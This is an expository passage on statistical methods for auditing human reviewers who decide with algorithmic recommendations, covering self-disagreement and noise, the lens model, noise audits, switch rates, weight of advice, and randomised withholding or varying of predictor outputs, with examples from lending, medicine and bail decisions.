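Standard intervals treat every case as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if a few reviewers decided most of them. A thousand decisions by four loan officers are strong evidence about those four but much weaker evidence about loan officers in general. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses data with a similar structure, in which 53 runners each contributed many cases. It resamples the runners, then the cases within each runner, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this 2,000 times. A lender could resample officers in the same way, although the result would still be rough with only four. For AC1, *Computing inter-rater reliability and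 its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) provides variance formulas that do not assume the raters are independent. Independence fails whenever the reviewer has seen the output and taken it into account.

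## Separating inconsistency from systematic disagreement

Some of the lender's 100 divergences may not be objections to the predictor's recommendation. People who judge the same case twice sometimes reach different answers because they were tired, distracted or in a different mood. When the decision is yes-or-no, one of those two answers must differ from the predictor's. An institution that treats every divergence as a considered objection will therefore overestimate how much independent judgement its reviewers exercise.

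*Noise* is variation in a reviewer's decisions on the same case. An institution can measure it with the *self-disagreement rate*, which is how often a reviewer decides a case differently when reviewing it blind a second time. Measuring this rate doesn't require knowing the true outcomes, and the rate sets a minimum for how often the reviewer's decisions will differ from any predictor's.

### How much divergence noise produces

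Suppose a reviewer who works without the predictor's output says yes to a particular case with probability $p$. Two separate readings differ when one is yes and the other no, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. The predictor's recommendation on the case is fixed, so the reviewer diverges from it with probability $1-p$ if it is yes and $p$ if it is no. Either way, the chance of divergence is at least $m$, the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This $m$ is also the chance that the reviewer departs from the answer they give more often.

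In terms of $m$, the chance that two readings differ is $2m(1-m)$. Since $m$ is at most one half, $1-m$ lies between one half and 1, and therefore

$$m \le 2m(1-m) \le 2m$$

Let $S$ be the self-disagreement rate, $\bar m$ the average of $m$ over all cases, and $D$ the rate of divergence from the predictor. Averaging gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}S \le \bar m \le S \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \ge \bar m \ge \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

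A reviewer with a self-disagreement rate of 20 percent departs from their own usual answers in 10 to 20 percent of cases. The reviewer therefore disagrees with any fixed predictor in at least 10 percent of cases, even if the predictor is always right or always gives the reviewer's usual answer.

The reviewer's position in that range depends on how the noise is spread across cases. If 40 percent of cases are toss-ups and the reviewer is consistent on the rest, the divergence rate is 20 percent. If every case is equally noisy, the rate is $(1-\sqrt{1-2S})/2$, or 11.3 percent, which is the lowest possible value when the two readings are independent. The simpler minimum, half the self-contradiction rate, holds even without independence. Each time two readings of a case differ, one of them differs from the recommendation, so the two rounds together contain at least as many divergences as self-contradictions,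 spread over twice as many decisions.

The rest of the divergence comes from cases where the reviewer's usual answer differs from the predictor's. Suppose the lender's officer never saw the predictor's output and, in a repeat test, gave a different answer the second time on 8 percent of applications. Even if the officer's usual answer matched the recommendation on all 1,000 applications, this inconsistency would produce between 42 and 80 divergences. The other 20 to 58 are evidence of settled disagreement. Having the officer read each application four or five times instead of twice would narrow the range.

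If the repeat test instead found a rate of 20 percent, an officer working without the output should diverge from it on at least 113 of the 1,000 applications, so the observed 100 would be surprisingly few. The officer may have seen the output when making the original decisions and moved towards it, or the repeat test may have used harder applications than the officer usually handles.

### Running a repeat test

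A hospital or lender can measure a reviewer's consistency by taking a sample of ordinary cases, changing names and other details that don't bear on the decision, and mixing the disguised cases into the reviewer's new work weeks or months later. The reviewer should not see the predictor's output either time, because a reviewer who copied it would look perfectly consistent. So old decisions made with the output on the screen cannot serve as the first reading.

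The time between repeat reviews matters because a reviewer who remembers a case may repeat the earlier answer. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, readers described breast masses on ultrasound three times, using a standard vocabulary. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for readings one month apart, 0.66 for two months and 0.56 for three months. Fading memory could explain the decline, but so could a gradual change in how the readers applied the vocabulary, which would make them contradict their earlier answers even if they were consistent on any given day.

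The two readings should otherwise be done under the same conditions. In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two pathologists in Uganda assessed 100 specimens twice, two weeks apart, using glass slides for one reading and digital images for the other. That design suits a comparison of the two media, but it would not isolate noise, because a changed diagnosis could come from the change of medium or from the pathologist's inconsistency.

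Repeat readings in medicine show that self-disagreement depends heavily on the kind of case. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies six months after reporting on them. They agreed with their own earlier diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive cancers, 84 percent of ductal carcinomas in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and only 53 percent of benign samples with atypical cells. A fixed predictor can match at most one of two conflicting diagnoses, so the pathologists would have diverged from it in at least 4, 8 and 24 percent of readings in the three groups. A single rate for all biopsies would hide how often pathologists change their diagnosis in borderline cases.

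Reviewers also differ from one another in consistency. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found kappas of 0.64 and 0.83 when two observers repeated their own final assessments of breast masses. These kappas can't go directly into the bound above, which requires the raw share of changed decisions. For numerical ratings, researchers usually report a correlation instead. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, cite a correlation of 0.61 between pathologists' two assessments of the severity of biopsy results. They also cite a finding that software developers' time estimates for the same task differed by an average of 71 percent between two days.

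None of these figures measures how often loan officers contradict themselves, so a lender would have to test its own officers. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If an officer changes 20 of 100 repeated decisions, the 95 percent interval for the self-disagreement rate runs from about 13 to 29 percent.

### The lens model

Psychologists have often estimated a person's consistency by checking how well a formula reproduces their judgements, which does not require showing them any case twice. They usually use Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats both the judgement and the true outcome as functions of the same *cues*. For a loan officer's estimate of default risk, the cues might be income, debt and past missed payments. A researcher uses the cues to fit two linear formulas, one that predicts the officer's estimates and one that predicts actual defaults.

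Each estimate then consists of the formula's prediction plus a leftover, and so does each outcome. The usual fitting method, least squares, makes the leftovers uncorrelated with the cues. The correlation between estimates and outcomes therefore has only two sources, which are the match between the two formulas and the match between the two sets of leftovers. Tucker expressed this in 1964 as the lens model equation:

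$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgements and the formula fitted to them. Researchers often call it consistency.
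- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person weights the cues much as the best linear formula would.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers.

If the leftovers in the officer's estimates were pure noise, they would be unrelated to the leftovers in the outcomes, and $C$ would be zero apart from sampling error. A positive $C$ suggests the officer has valid knowledge the formula lacks. The officer may have noticed in conversation that an applicant's income is about to fall, or may combine the cues in a way no weighted sum can express.

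A low $R_s$ is a poor measure of noise because systematic judgement can lower it too. For example, a doctor might order a scan whenever exactly one of two blood tests is abnormal, because the two should normally rise together. If each test is abnormal in half the patients, a linear formula based on the test results has an $R_s$ of zero. The doctor's self-disagreement rate is also zero, since the doctor would make the same decision if shown any of the cases again.

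Someone who follows a simple rule exactly can still look inconsistent. Suppose an officer adds up an applicant's cues with fixed weights and refuses whenever the total exceeds a cut-off. If the totals follow a normal distribution and the officer refuses half of the applicants, $R_s$ for the yes-or-no decisions is only about 0.80, because a straight line cannot reproduce a sudden jump from grant to refuse.

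$C$ can't fully separate inconsistency from systematic disagreement either. An officer might consistently mark down applicants for untidy handwriting, which is not among the cues and has no bearing on default. $C$ would then be zero, as it would for random error. Repeat readings can distinguish the two. If $r_t$ is the correlation between two blind readings of the same cases, about $1-r_t$ of the variance in the ratings is noise. The linear formula accounts for $R_s^2$, and the remaining $r_t - R_s^2$ is systematic judgement that the formula doesn't capture, whether valid or not.

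### Models that outperform the people they imitate

If most of what a formula fails to predict in a person's judgements is noise, replacing the person with the formula should improve accuracy. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists and the records of 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' diagnoses.

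For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86 percent), the formula built to imitate them predicted the diagnoses better than they did. The average improvement was small, with the correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.31. Goldberg also tested the formulas on patients whose ratings hadn't been used to build them. Formulas built from half the patients were still more accurate than the psychologists in 86 percent of comparisons, and formulas built from only a tenth were more accurate in 72 percent.

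The lens model equation shows why the improvement was small. A perfectly consistent formula has a correlation of $GR_e$ with the outcomes, so its advantage over the person is

$$GR_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is what the formula gains by applying the person's weights every time, and the second is what it loses by discarding valid knowledge. With Goldberg's averages, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. So the psychologists' departures from their formulas were not all noise, even though the psychologists had no information beyond the questionnaire.

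Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings from 86 papers. This table shows the averages from the 2007 version beside Goldberg's figures.

| | Typical psychologist | Average rating of all 29 psychologists | Mean over 259 task settings |
|---|---|---|---|
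| Achievement, $r_a$ | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Matching of weights, $G$ | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Predictability of outcomes, $R_e$ | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Fit to the person's judgements, $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of leftovers, $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the formula, $GR_e$ | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The formulas in the meta-analysis would have had an average correlation of 0.64 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the people. The 0.64 is an estimate from the equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test requires new cases. They also set $C$ to zero for many experiments that did not report it. They considered this reasonable given how researchers had generated the data, but it makes the average $C$ of 0.05 a weak guide to what experienced professionals know. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*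 adds that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts of study design.

The differences between settings matter more for someone auditing a reviewer. $C$ averaged 0.17 in settings with experts and 0.03 in settings with novices. It was also higher where people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than where the researcher supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people who found or assessed their own cues used information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. The formulas' advantage over people was larger when the researcher supplied the cues and when people started with less expertise. The case for replacing a loan officer with a formula is therefore weaker if the officer interviews applicants than if the officer only reads the form.

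Goldberg argued that the formulas had an advantage because they removed human unreliability. He cited a decade of research in which linear formulas predicted people's judgements about as well as the reliability of those judgements allowed. His conclusion depends on how consistently each psychologist would rate the same patients twice, which he did not test. An $R_s$ of 0.77 means that the formula accounts for 59 percent of the variance in a typical psychologist's ratings. If the psychologists' repeat ratings correlated at 0.61, like those of the pathologists, nearly all of the other 41 percent would be noise. If they correlated at 0.90, noise would account for only 10 percent and systematic judgement for the remaining 31.

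The formulas may also succeed partly because linear formulas in general predict well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that linear models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition even when every cue has the same weight. An equal-weight formula isn't based on anyone's judgments, so its success cannot come from removing the noise in a particular person's policy. Goldberg cites an experiment in which a volunteer learned a deliberately non-linear rule. By the end of training, the volunteer's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones, while a linear formula fitted to the volunteer's answers reached 0.89. A formula can therefore outperform a person without describing how the person thinks or how the task works.

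Goldberg's results for the average rating of all 29 psychologists also support the noise explanation only in part. Averaging raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89 and made the ratings more accurate than the formula that imitated them (0.35 compared with 0.33). Goldberg attributed the rise in $R_s$ to the removal of unreliability, but averaging also cancels out views that one psychologist holds consistently and the others don't share.

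### Bail decisions that fit simple rules

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found human judgement to be more orderly in bail hearings. The study covers 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant go free without paying cash up front. The magistrates refused 82.5 percent of the time.

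Manchanda and colleagues used decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25. For each magistrate, they first generated every small tree that performed within 1 percent of the best one. They then set aside the decisions that none of these trees reproduced, which were about 18 percent of all decisions and between 2 and 33 percent for individual magistrates. Finally, they fitted one tree of at most five levels to each magistrate's remaining decisions. These trees matched 75 to 100 percent of those decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

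Those percentages overstate how closely the magistrates' decisions follow rules. Manchanda and colleagues had removed the decisions that similar trees got wrong, and they measured the fit on the same cases they used to build the final trees. A tree that matches 90 percent of the remaining decisions matches only about 74 percent of all decisions if it fails on the ones removed. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60 to 99 percent across magistrates. One magistrate's final tree still missed 23 percent of decisions even though it was complex enough to overfit.

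Frequent refusals don't fully explain this result, however. Manchanda and colleagues also report the average of the accuracy on granted bonds and the accuracy on refused ones. Always guessing "refused" would give an average of 50 percent, while one magistrate's tree reached 93 percent.

The decisions that Manchanda and colleagues set aside are the most relevant to measuring noise. They read the records of 100 of these decisions and traced every one to a mistake on a form, to charges in another county, or to case details missing from the data. For example, two defendants accused of family assault had similar recorded features, but the magistrate released only the one whose alleged violence was less severe. A magistrate who read both files again might well make the same two decisions. The noise that Manchanda and colleagues describe in these cases is in the court data. An auditor who removed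 such cases would discard the ones where the magistrate may have known something the data left out.

The finding that all 100 had an explanation is weaker than it looks, because magistrates have to give reasons when they require cash bail, and most descriptions of an alleged offence contain details that a database omits. A reader looking for such a detail would probably also find one in many of the decisions that the trees reproduced. Reading a sample of those decisions would have shown whether the missing details set the other 100 apart.

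Manchanda and colleagues also estimated how consistent the magistrates were by comparing decisions on similar cases. The same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time. They compared this with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, but a magistrate who refused 82.5 percent of cases at random would reach the same result in about 71 percent of pairs. The right benchmark for each magistrate depends on that magistrate's refusal rate and on how the researchers sampled the pairs. The other 24 percent doesn't measure how often magistrates disagreed with themselves, since two similar cases can still differ in ways that justify different decisions.

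### What repeat testing misses

A reviewer can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. An officer who refuses every applicant from one part of town has a self-disagreement rate of zero on those applications, whether the refusals are unfounded or based on correct information that a large employer there is about to close. Repeat testing shows that the officer consistently disagrees with the predictor, but determining whether the disagreement is justified requires evidence about which applicants repay.

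Testing one person repeatedly doesn't show whether a colleague would decide the same way. If one officer always refuses the riskiest 10 percent of applicants and another always refuses the riskiest 30 percent, both are consistent. But they disagree on a fifth of all applications, so an applicant's chances depend on which officer decides.

Noise audits measure these differences by giving several people the same cases. Kahneman and colleagues ran audits at two financial services organisations, with about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other. Managers wrote realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. All the employees in an organisation took part on the same day, so that word would not spread, and nobody told them the exercise was about reliability.

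For each pair of employees, the auditors divided the difference between the two valuations by their average. Valuations of $600 and $1,000, for instance, differ by 50 percent of their average. Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 percent, but the average difference was 48 percent in the first organisation and 60 percent in the second. Employees with at least five years' experience differed by about as much as everyone else. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a similar audit at an insurer, where the median difference was 55 percent for underwriters pricing the same policies and 43 percent for adjusters settling the same claims.

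These figures combine each person's own noise with stable differences between people, so they are not self-disagreement rates and a lender can't put them into the bound for a single reviewer. Some of those differences are in overall severity. Others, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call pattern noise, are in how people respond to particular kinds of case. In a passage that Econlib quotes from their later book, also called *Noise*, they argue that pattern noise accounts for most of the variation.

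A lender can separate the two components by having two officers each read the same applications twice. If the officers say yes to an application with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that they disagree with each other is

$$p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The first two terms add up to the average of the officers' self-disagreement rates, and the last term measures the stable difference between the officers. If each officer contradicts themselves on 8 percent of applications and the two disagree with each other on 25 percent, noise accounts for 8 of the 25 percentage points and stable differences account for the other 17.

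The bail study suggests the same conclusion, although no two magistrates could be given the same case. Different magistrates reached the same result on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the same magistrate. The trees fitted to two of the magistrates made opposite predictions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in the cases each magistrate received. Manchanda and colleagues detected such differences but judged them unlikely to change their conclusions much.

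## Testing whether the prediction changed the decision

Repeat testing shows how consistent the lender's officers are, but not whether the prediction changes their decisions. Asking them would not settle this either, because people's opinion of advice may not match how much they rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

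*Influence* is a change in the decision that the output causes. To measure it, an auditor must find out what the reviewer would have decided with no output, or with a different one. The easiest experiment is to record the reviewer's decision before and after the output appears. It takes more effort to withhold the output at random, vary it at random, or plant wrong outputs, but these experiments give stronger evidence. An institution that can't experiment may be able to compare past cases on either side of a cut-off.

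### Recording the decision before and after

In this design, the reviewer reads the case and records a decision, then sees the algorithm's prediction and confirms or changes the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used this design in *More Isn't Always Better*. They asked 348 people recruited online to predict things like whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants gave a first answer and their confidence in it, then read predictions and explanations from one or more AI models, each right 70 percent of the time. To show that they had read each explanation, they picked out the features it highlighted. They then answered again.

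The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes their decision to match the predictor. Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 cases, initially disagrees with the predictor in 140, and switches in 112 of them. The switch rate is 112/140, or 80 percent. Final agreement is (860 + 112)/1,000, or 97.2 percent, but the reviewer already agreed with the predictor in 86 percent of cases before its output could have influenced them.

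The table compares this reviewer, A, with two others.

| Reviewer | First disagrees | Switches | Final agreement | Switches as a share of all cases | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 112 | 97.2% | 11.2% | 80% |
| B | 28 | 0 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 400 | 112 | 71.2% | 11.2% | 28% |

A and B have the same final agreement, although B never switched. A and C switched in the same share of all cases, but C kept most of the decisions that the predictor contradicted. Only the switch rate is different for all three, because it leaves out cases where the prediction already matched the reviewer's initial decision.

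These figures assume that reviewers never abandon a first answer that the predictor supports. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that its participants almost never did. But an output that agrees with the reviewer can still have effects that the switch rate does not capture. For example, a doctor may stop looking for other explanations after seeing it.

Noise can inflate the switch rate. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who disagrees with the predictor and then changes their mind for any reason will agree with it. An auditor can correct for this by withholding the output in a random sample of cases and still asking for a second decision. If the reviewer switches to the predictor's hidden recommendation in 10 percent of the initial disagreements in that sample, the output accounts for only about 70 points of the 80-point switch rate. The correction matters most when the two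 decisions are far apart in time, because the reviewer may have forgotten the first.

Estimates of the switch rate can also be imprecise, because they use only the cases with initial disagreement. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that restricting its analysis to these cases greatly reduced its statistical power and left it unable to detect significant differences. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 such trials from 27 participants. It found no evidence that the link between people's initial confidence and their adoption of the AI's answer differed between two kinds of support, but the 95 percent interval for the ratio of odds ratios ran from 0.56 to 1.59, which is compatible with a moderate difference in either direction.

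### Switching when the predictor is right

An 80 percent switch rate could reflect good judgement or blind deference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures to tell these apart in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases the reviewer corrects, out of those where the reviewer was initially wrong and the predictor was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases where the reviewer keeps the right answer, out of those where the reviewer was initially right and the predictor was wrong.

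Suppose reviewer A initially disagreed with the predictor in 140 cases, and the predictor was right in 100 of them and A in the other 40. If A switched to the predictor's answer in 90 of the 100 and 22 of the 40, relative AI reliance is 90 percent and relative self-reliance is 18/40, or 45 percent. A ends up right in 108 of the 140 cases, compared with 40 before seeing the prediction and 100 if A had always followed it.

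If A had switched in 80 percent of cases regardless of who was right, the two measures would be 80 and 20 percent, and A would be right in only 88 cases. The two measures add up to 100 percent whenever switching is unrelated to who is right, as it would be for Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. The amount by which their sum exceeds 100 percent, 35 points in the original example, measures how well A tells good advice from bad.

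Reporting only one of the measures can make an intervention look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-only explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

Separating overrides of right advice from overrides of wrong advice also requires care. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice designed to be wrong in exactly 25 percent of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of all trials, made up of 20.8 percent where the advice was right and 9.7 percent where it was wrong. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

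Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so rejecting advice indiscriminately would have introduced three errors for each one it corrected. Participants rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell them apart. These percentages are not switch rates, because participants did not answer before seeing the advice, and those who accepted it may have given the same answer without it.

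Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the predictor turned out to be right. A doctor should follow the predictor when she has good reason to think it is more likely than she is to be right, even though it will sometimes be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the predictor's. They divide people's shortfall from this ideal into the loss from following the predictor too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

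Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the wrong recommendations. The main version of the analysis gives the ideal decision-maker an unrealistic advantage because it fits the benchmark to the observed answers. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supports the same conclusions.

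All these measures require the true answers. The lender could calculate the measures for a test set of old loans with known outcomes, but not for the applications its officers refuse.

### Weight of advice

When the reviewer gives a number instead of a yes or no, researchers usually measure how far the estimate moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

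If an officer first estimates the risk of default at 5 percent, sees a prediction of 25 percent and settles on 13 percent, the weight of advice is 8/20, or 0.4. The officer would still grant the loan, because 13 percent is below the lender's 15 percent cut-off. The predictor has changed the officer's estimate without changing the decision, so a switch rate would not record any influence.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people gave forecasting advice an average weight of 0.41 when it came from a personal AI and 0.44 when it came from a human expert. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or that two-fifths of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. The second pattern would be more worrying in a hospital, so an auditor should report the whole distribution.

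The measure is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a small revision can then produce a huge ratio. The forecasting study therefore excluded cases with gaps below five units and truncated the ratios to between 0 and 1. Truncation hides whether people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

The weight can also vary with the size of the gap. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards algorithmic estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. In the forecasting study, a method that gives large gaps more influence raised the estimate for the human expert from 0.44 to 0.55, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.71.

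### How a first answer can change the second

Recording a first decision may itself change the final one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper says it is not yet known whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people stick to a wrong first answer.

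The order in which people see information seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews had the most influence when people saw them first. People who had already read users' reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of recording an answer first, because those people had gained other information as well as formed an opinion.

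Fogliato and colleagues ran a more direct test, described by Guo and colleagues. They randomly assigned people predicting rearrest either to see the algorithm's prediction alongside the defendant's profile or to make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Accuracy and error rates did not clearly differ between the two groups. Guo and colleagues argue that this result should be re-examined because the best achievable performance differed between the groups. Similar accuracy also would not prove that the algorithm influenced both groups equally, since extra switches to right answers and to wrong answers can cancel out.

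A switch rate therefore measures the recommendation's influence on reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing it. If officers normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, the switch rate may understate its usual influence on them. The lender could check by requiring officers to answer first on a random half of applications, then comparing how often the final decisions in each half differ from the predictor's recommendations.

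### Randomly withholding the output

Withholding the algorithm's output from a random share of cases or reviewers makes it unnecessary to record reviewers' answers before they see the output. The divergence rate without the output is how often reviewers and the algorithm disagree when the output has no influence, which the formula for expected agreement can only estimate. The difference between this rate and the divergence rate with the output is the average effect of showing it. Noise affects both groups, so it does not create an apparent effect.

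The reduction in divergence can also be turned into an estimate of the switch rate. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the divergence rates without and with the output. Let $s$ be the share of would-be disagreements that become agreements when the reviewer sees the output, and $w$ the share of would-be agreements that become disagreements. Then

$$D_1 = D_0(1-s) + (1-D_0)w \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D_0-D_1}{D_0} = s - w\,\frac{1-D_0}{D_0}$$

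If reviewers disagree with the algorithm in 14 percent of cases when they don't see its prediction and 2.8 percent when they do, the ratio is 11.2/14, or 80 percent. This equals $s$ only if seeing the prediction never turns agreement into disagreement. If it did so in even 1 percent of the cases where reviewers would otherwise have agreed, the ratio would be about 6 percentage points below $s$.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) compared how people classified images when they could see a model's prediction and when it was withheld. For each image, it measured the difference in the share of people who agreed with the model. Agreement was higher when people saw the prediction, by 11.6 percentage points for decisions people made with low confidence and 4.5 points for those they made with high confidence. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction did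 significantly worse than chance.

Withholding the predictor's outputs can underestimate their influence if reviewers have learned from earlier ones. Even with a blank screen, an officer who has seen hundreds of recommendations may refuse the same applicants the predictor would. Giving some officers no outputs from the start avoids this, but requires more officers. A blank screen may also make reviewers more careful than usual. Withholding measures only the average effect, so opposite effects can cancel out. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

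### Keeping the two judgements independent

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared advice-taking with a procedure that prevents any influence from the AI on people's decisions. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they don't, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, including skin lesions, fake videos and predictions of rearrest.

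The independent procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). People who received advice usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80 percent of those where it was wrong. A second person working alone agreed with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent where it was wrong. The procedure still did better because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

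Some of the gain may come from adding a second person rather than from independence. The procedure uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advice-takers worked alone. A fairer test would give advice-takers a second opinion in the same share of cases.

The 34 and 80 percent figures combine two kinds of evidence. In six datasets, the same people decided with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could count switches directly. Two of the six contain colonoscopy readings from sessions at least two weeks apart, so some of those switches may be noise.

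In the other four datasets, separate groups decided with and without advice. For each case, Berger and colleagues divided the reduction in disagreement by the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI, much as in the formula above. If the group with advice disagreed more than the unaided group, they set the result to zero. Setting negative results to zero can make advice appear to influence people when it doesn't, especially if groups are small. Suppose half of all people disagree with the AI on a case, the advice has no effect, and each group has five members. Chance differences between the groups would produce an average adoption rate of about 19 percent. The problem mainly affects the hotel-review dataset, which had only five unaided answers per review, while the other three had many more.

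### Randomly varying the score

An institution may be unwilling to withhold a useful score or to show one it knows is wrong. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems in the admissions experiment described earlier by showing officers scores from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. One model was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two, and the officers did not know which had produced the score they saw.

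The experiment estimates the effect of seeing the higher score instead of the lower one for the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed. It assumes that nothing else about the review depends on which score appears, and that one applicant's score does not affect another's chances. The second assumption could fail because places are limited, but Lee and colleagues expected this effect to be negligible in such a large pool.

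Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.29 percentage points when the first model produced it and by 0.56 points when the second did. The combined estimate was 0.42 points, and none of the three results was statistically significant. But the two scores differed by only one or two points out of ten for 72 percent of these applicants, so the experiment mostly tested small changes in the score.

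If scores swayed the officers, larger gaps should have had larger effects, and the results are too imprecise to rule this out. The admission rates that Lee and colleagues report imply an average effect of about 0.15 percentage points for gaps of one or two points and about 1 percentage point for gaps of three to six. The second estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so it is not quite statistically significant. Some individual gaps raised admissions and others lowered them. In one comparison, showing a score three points higher raised the admission rate from 1.6 to 5.3 percent (p = 0.001), although the published table gives this effect a minus sign. In another, showing a score five points higher lowered the rate from 4.7 percent to zero (p = 0.013). Lee and colleagues doubt that these isolated results reflect a consistent pattern of influence.

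The small overall effect may mean that the officers gave the score little weight, or that they relied on it in general but discounted modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every applicant had a score. For the same reason, it can't detect effects of having a score at all, such as officers spending less time on the file.

The officers used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. A lender whose predictor recommends a decision might find that it influences its officers' decisions much more. The lender could repeat the experiment with two similarly accurate models, using applications that one model recommends granting and the other recommends refusing.

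### Planting wrong outputs

To test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, an auditor can take cases with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the reviewers' work. Some regulators advise institutions to do this, and researchers have run clinical trials with deliberately wrong advice. In live work, someone must intercept accepted errors before they affect a patient or applicant.

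The share of planted errors that reviewers catch doesn't by itself measure the algorithm's influence on them. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. The auditor therefore also needs cases with correct recommendations, and a comparison group that sees the same cases with no recommendation. If reviewers decide 95 percent of the test cases correctly without a recommendation and 90 percent correctly with a wrong one, the wrong recommendation has lowered their accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

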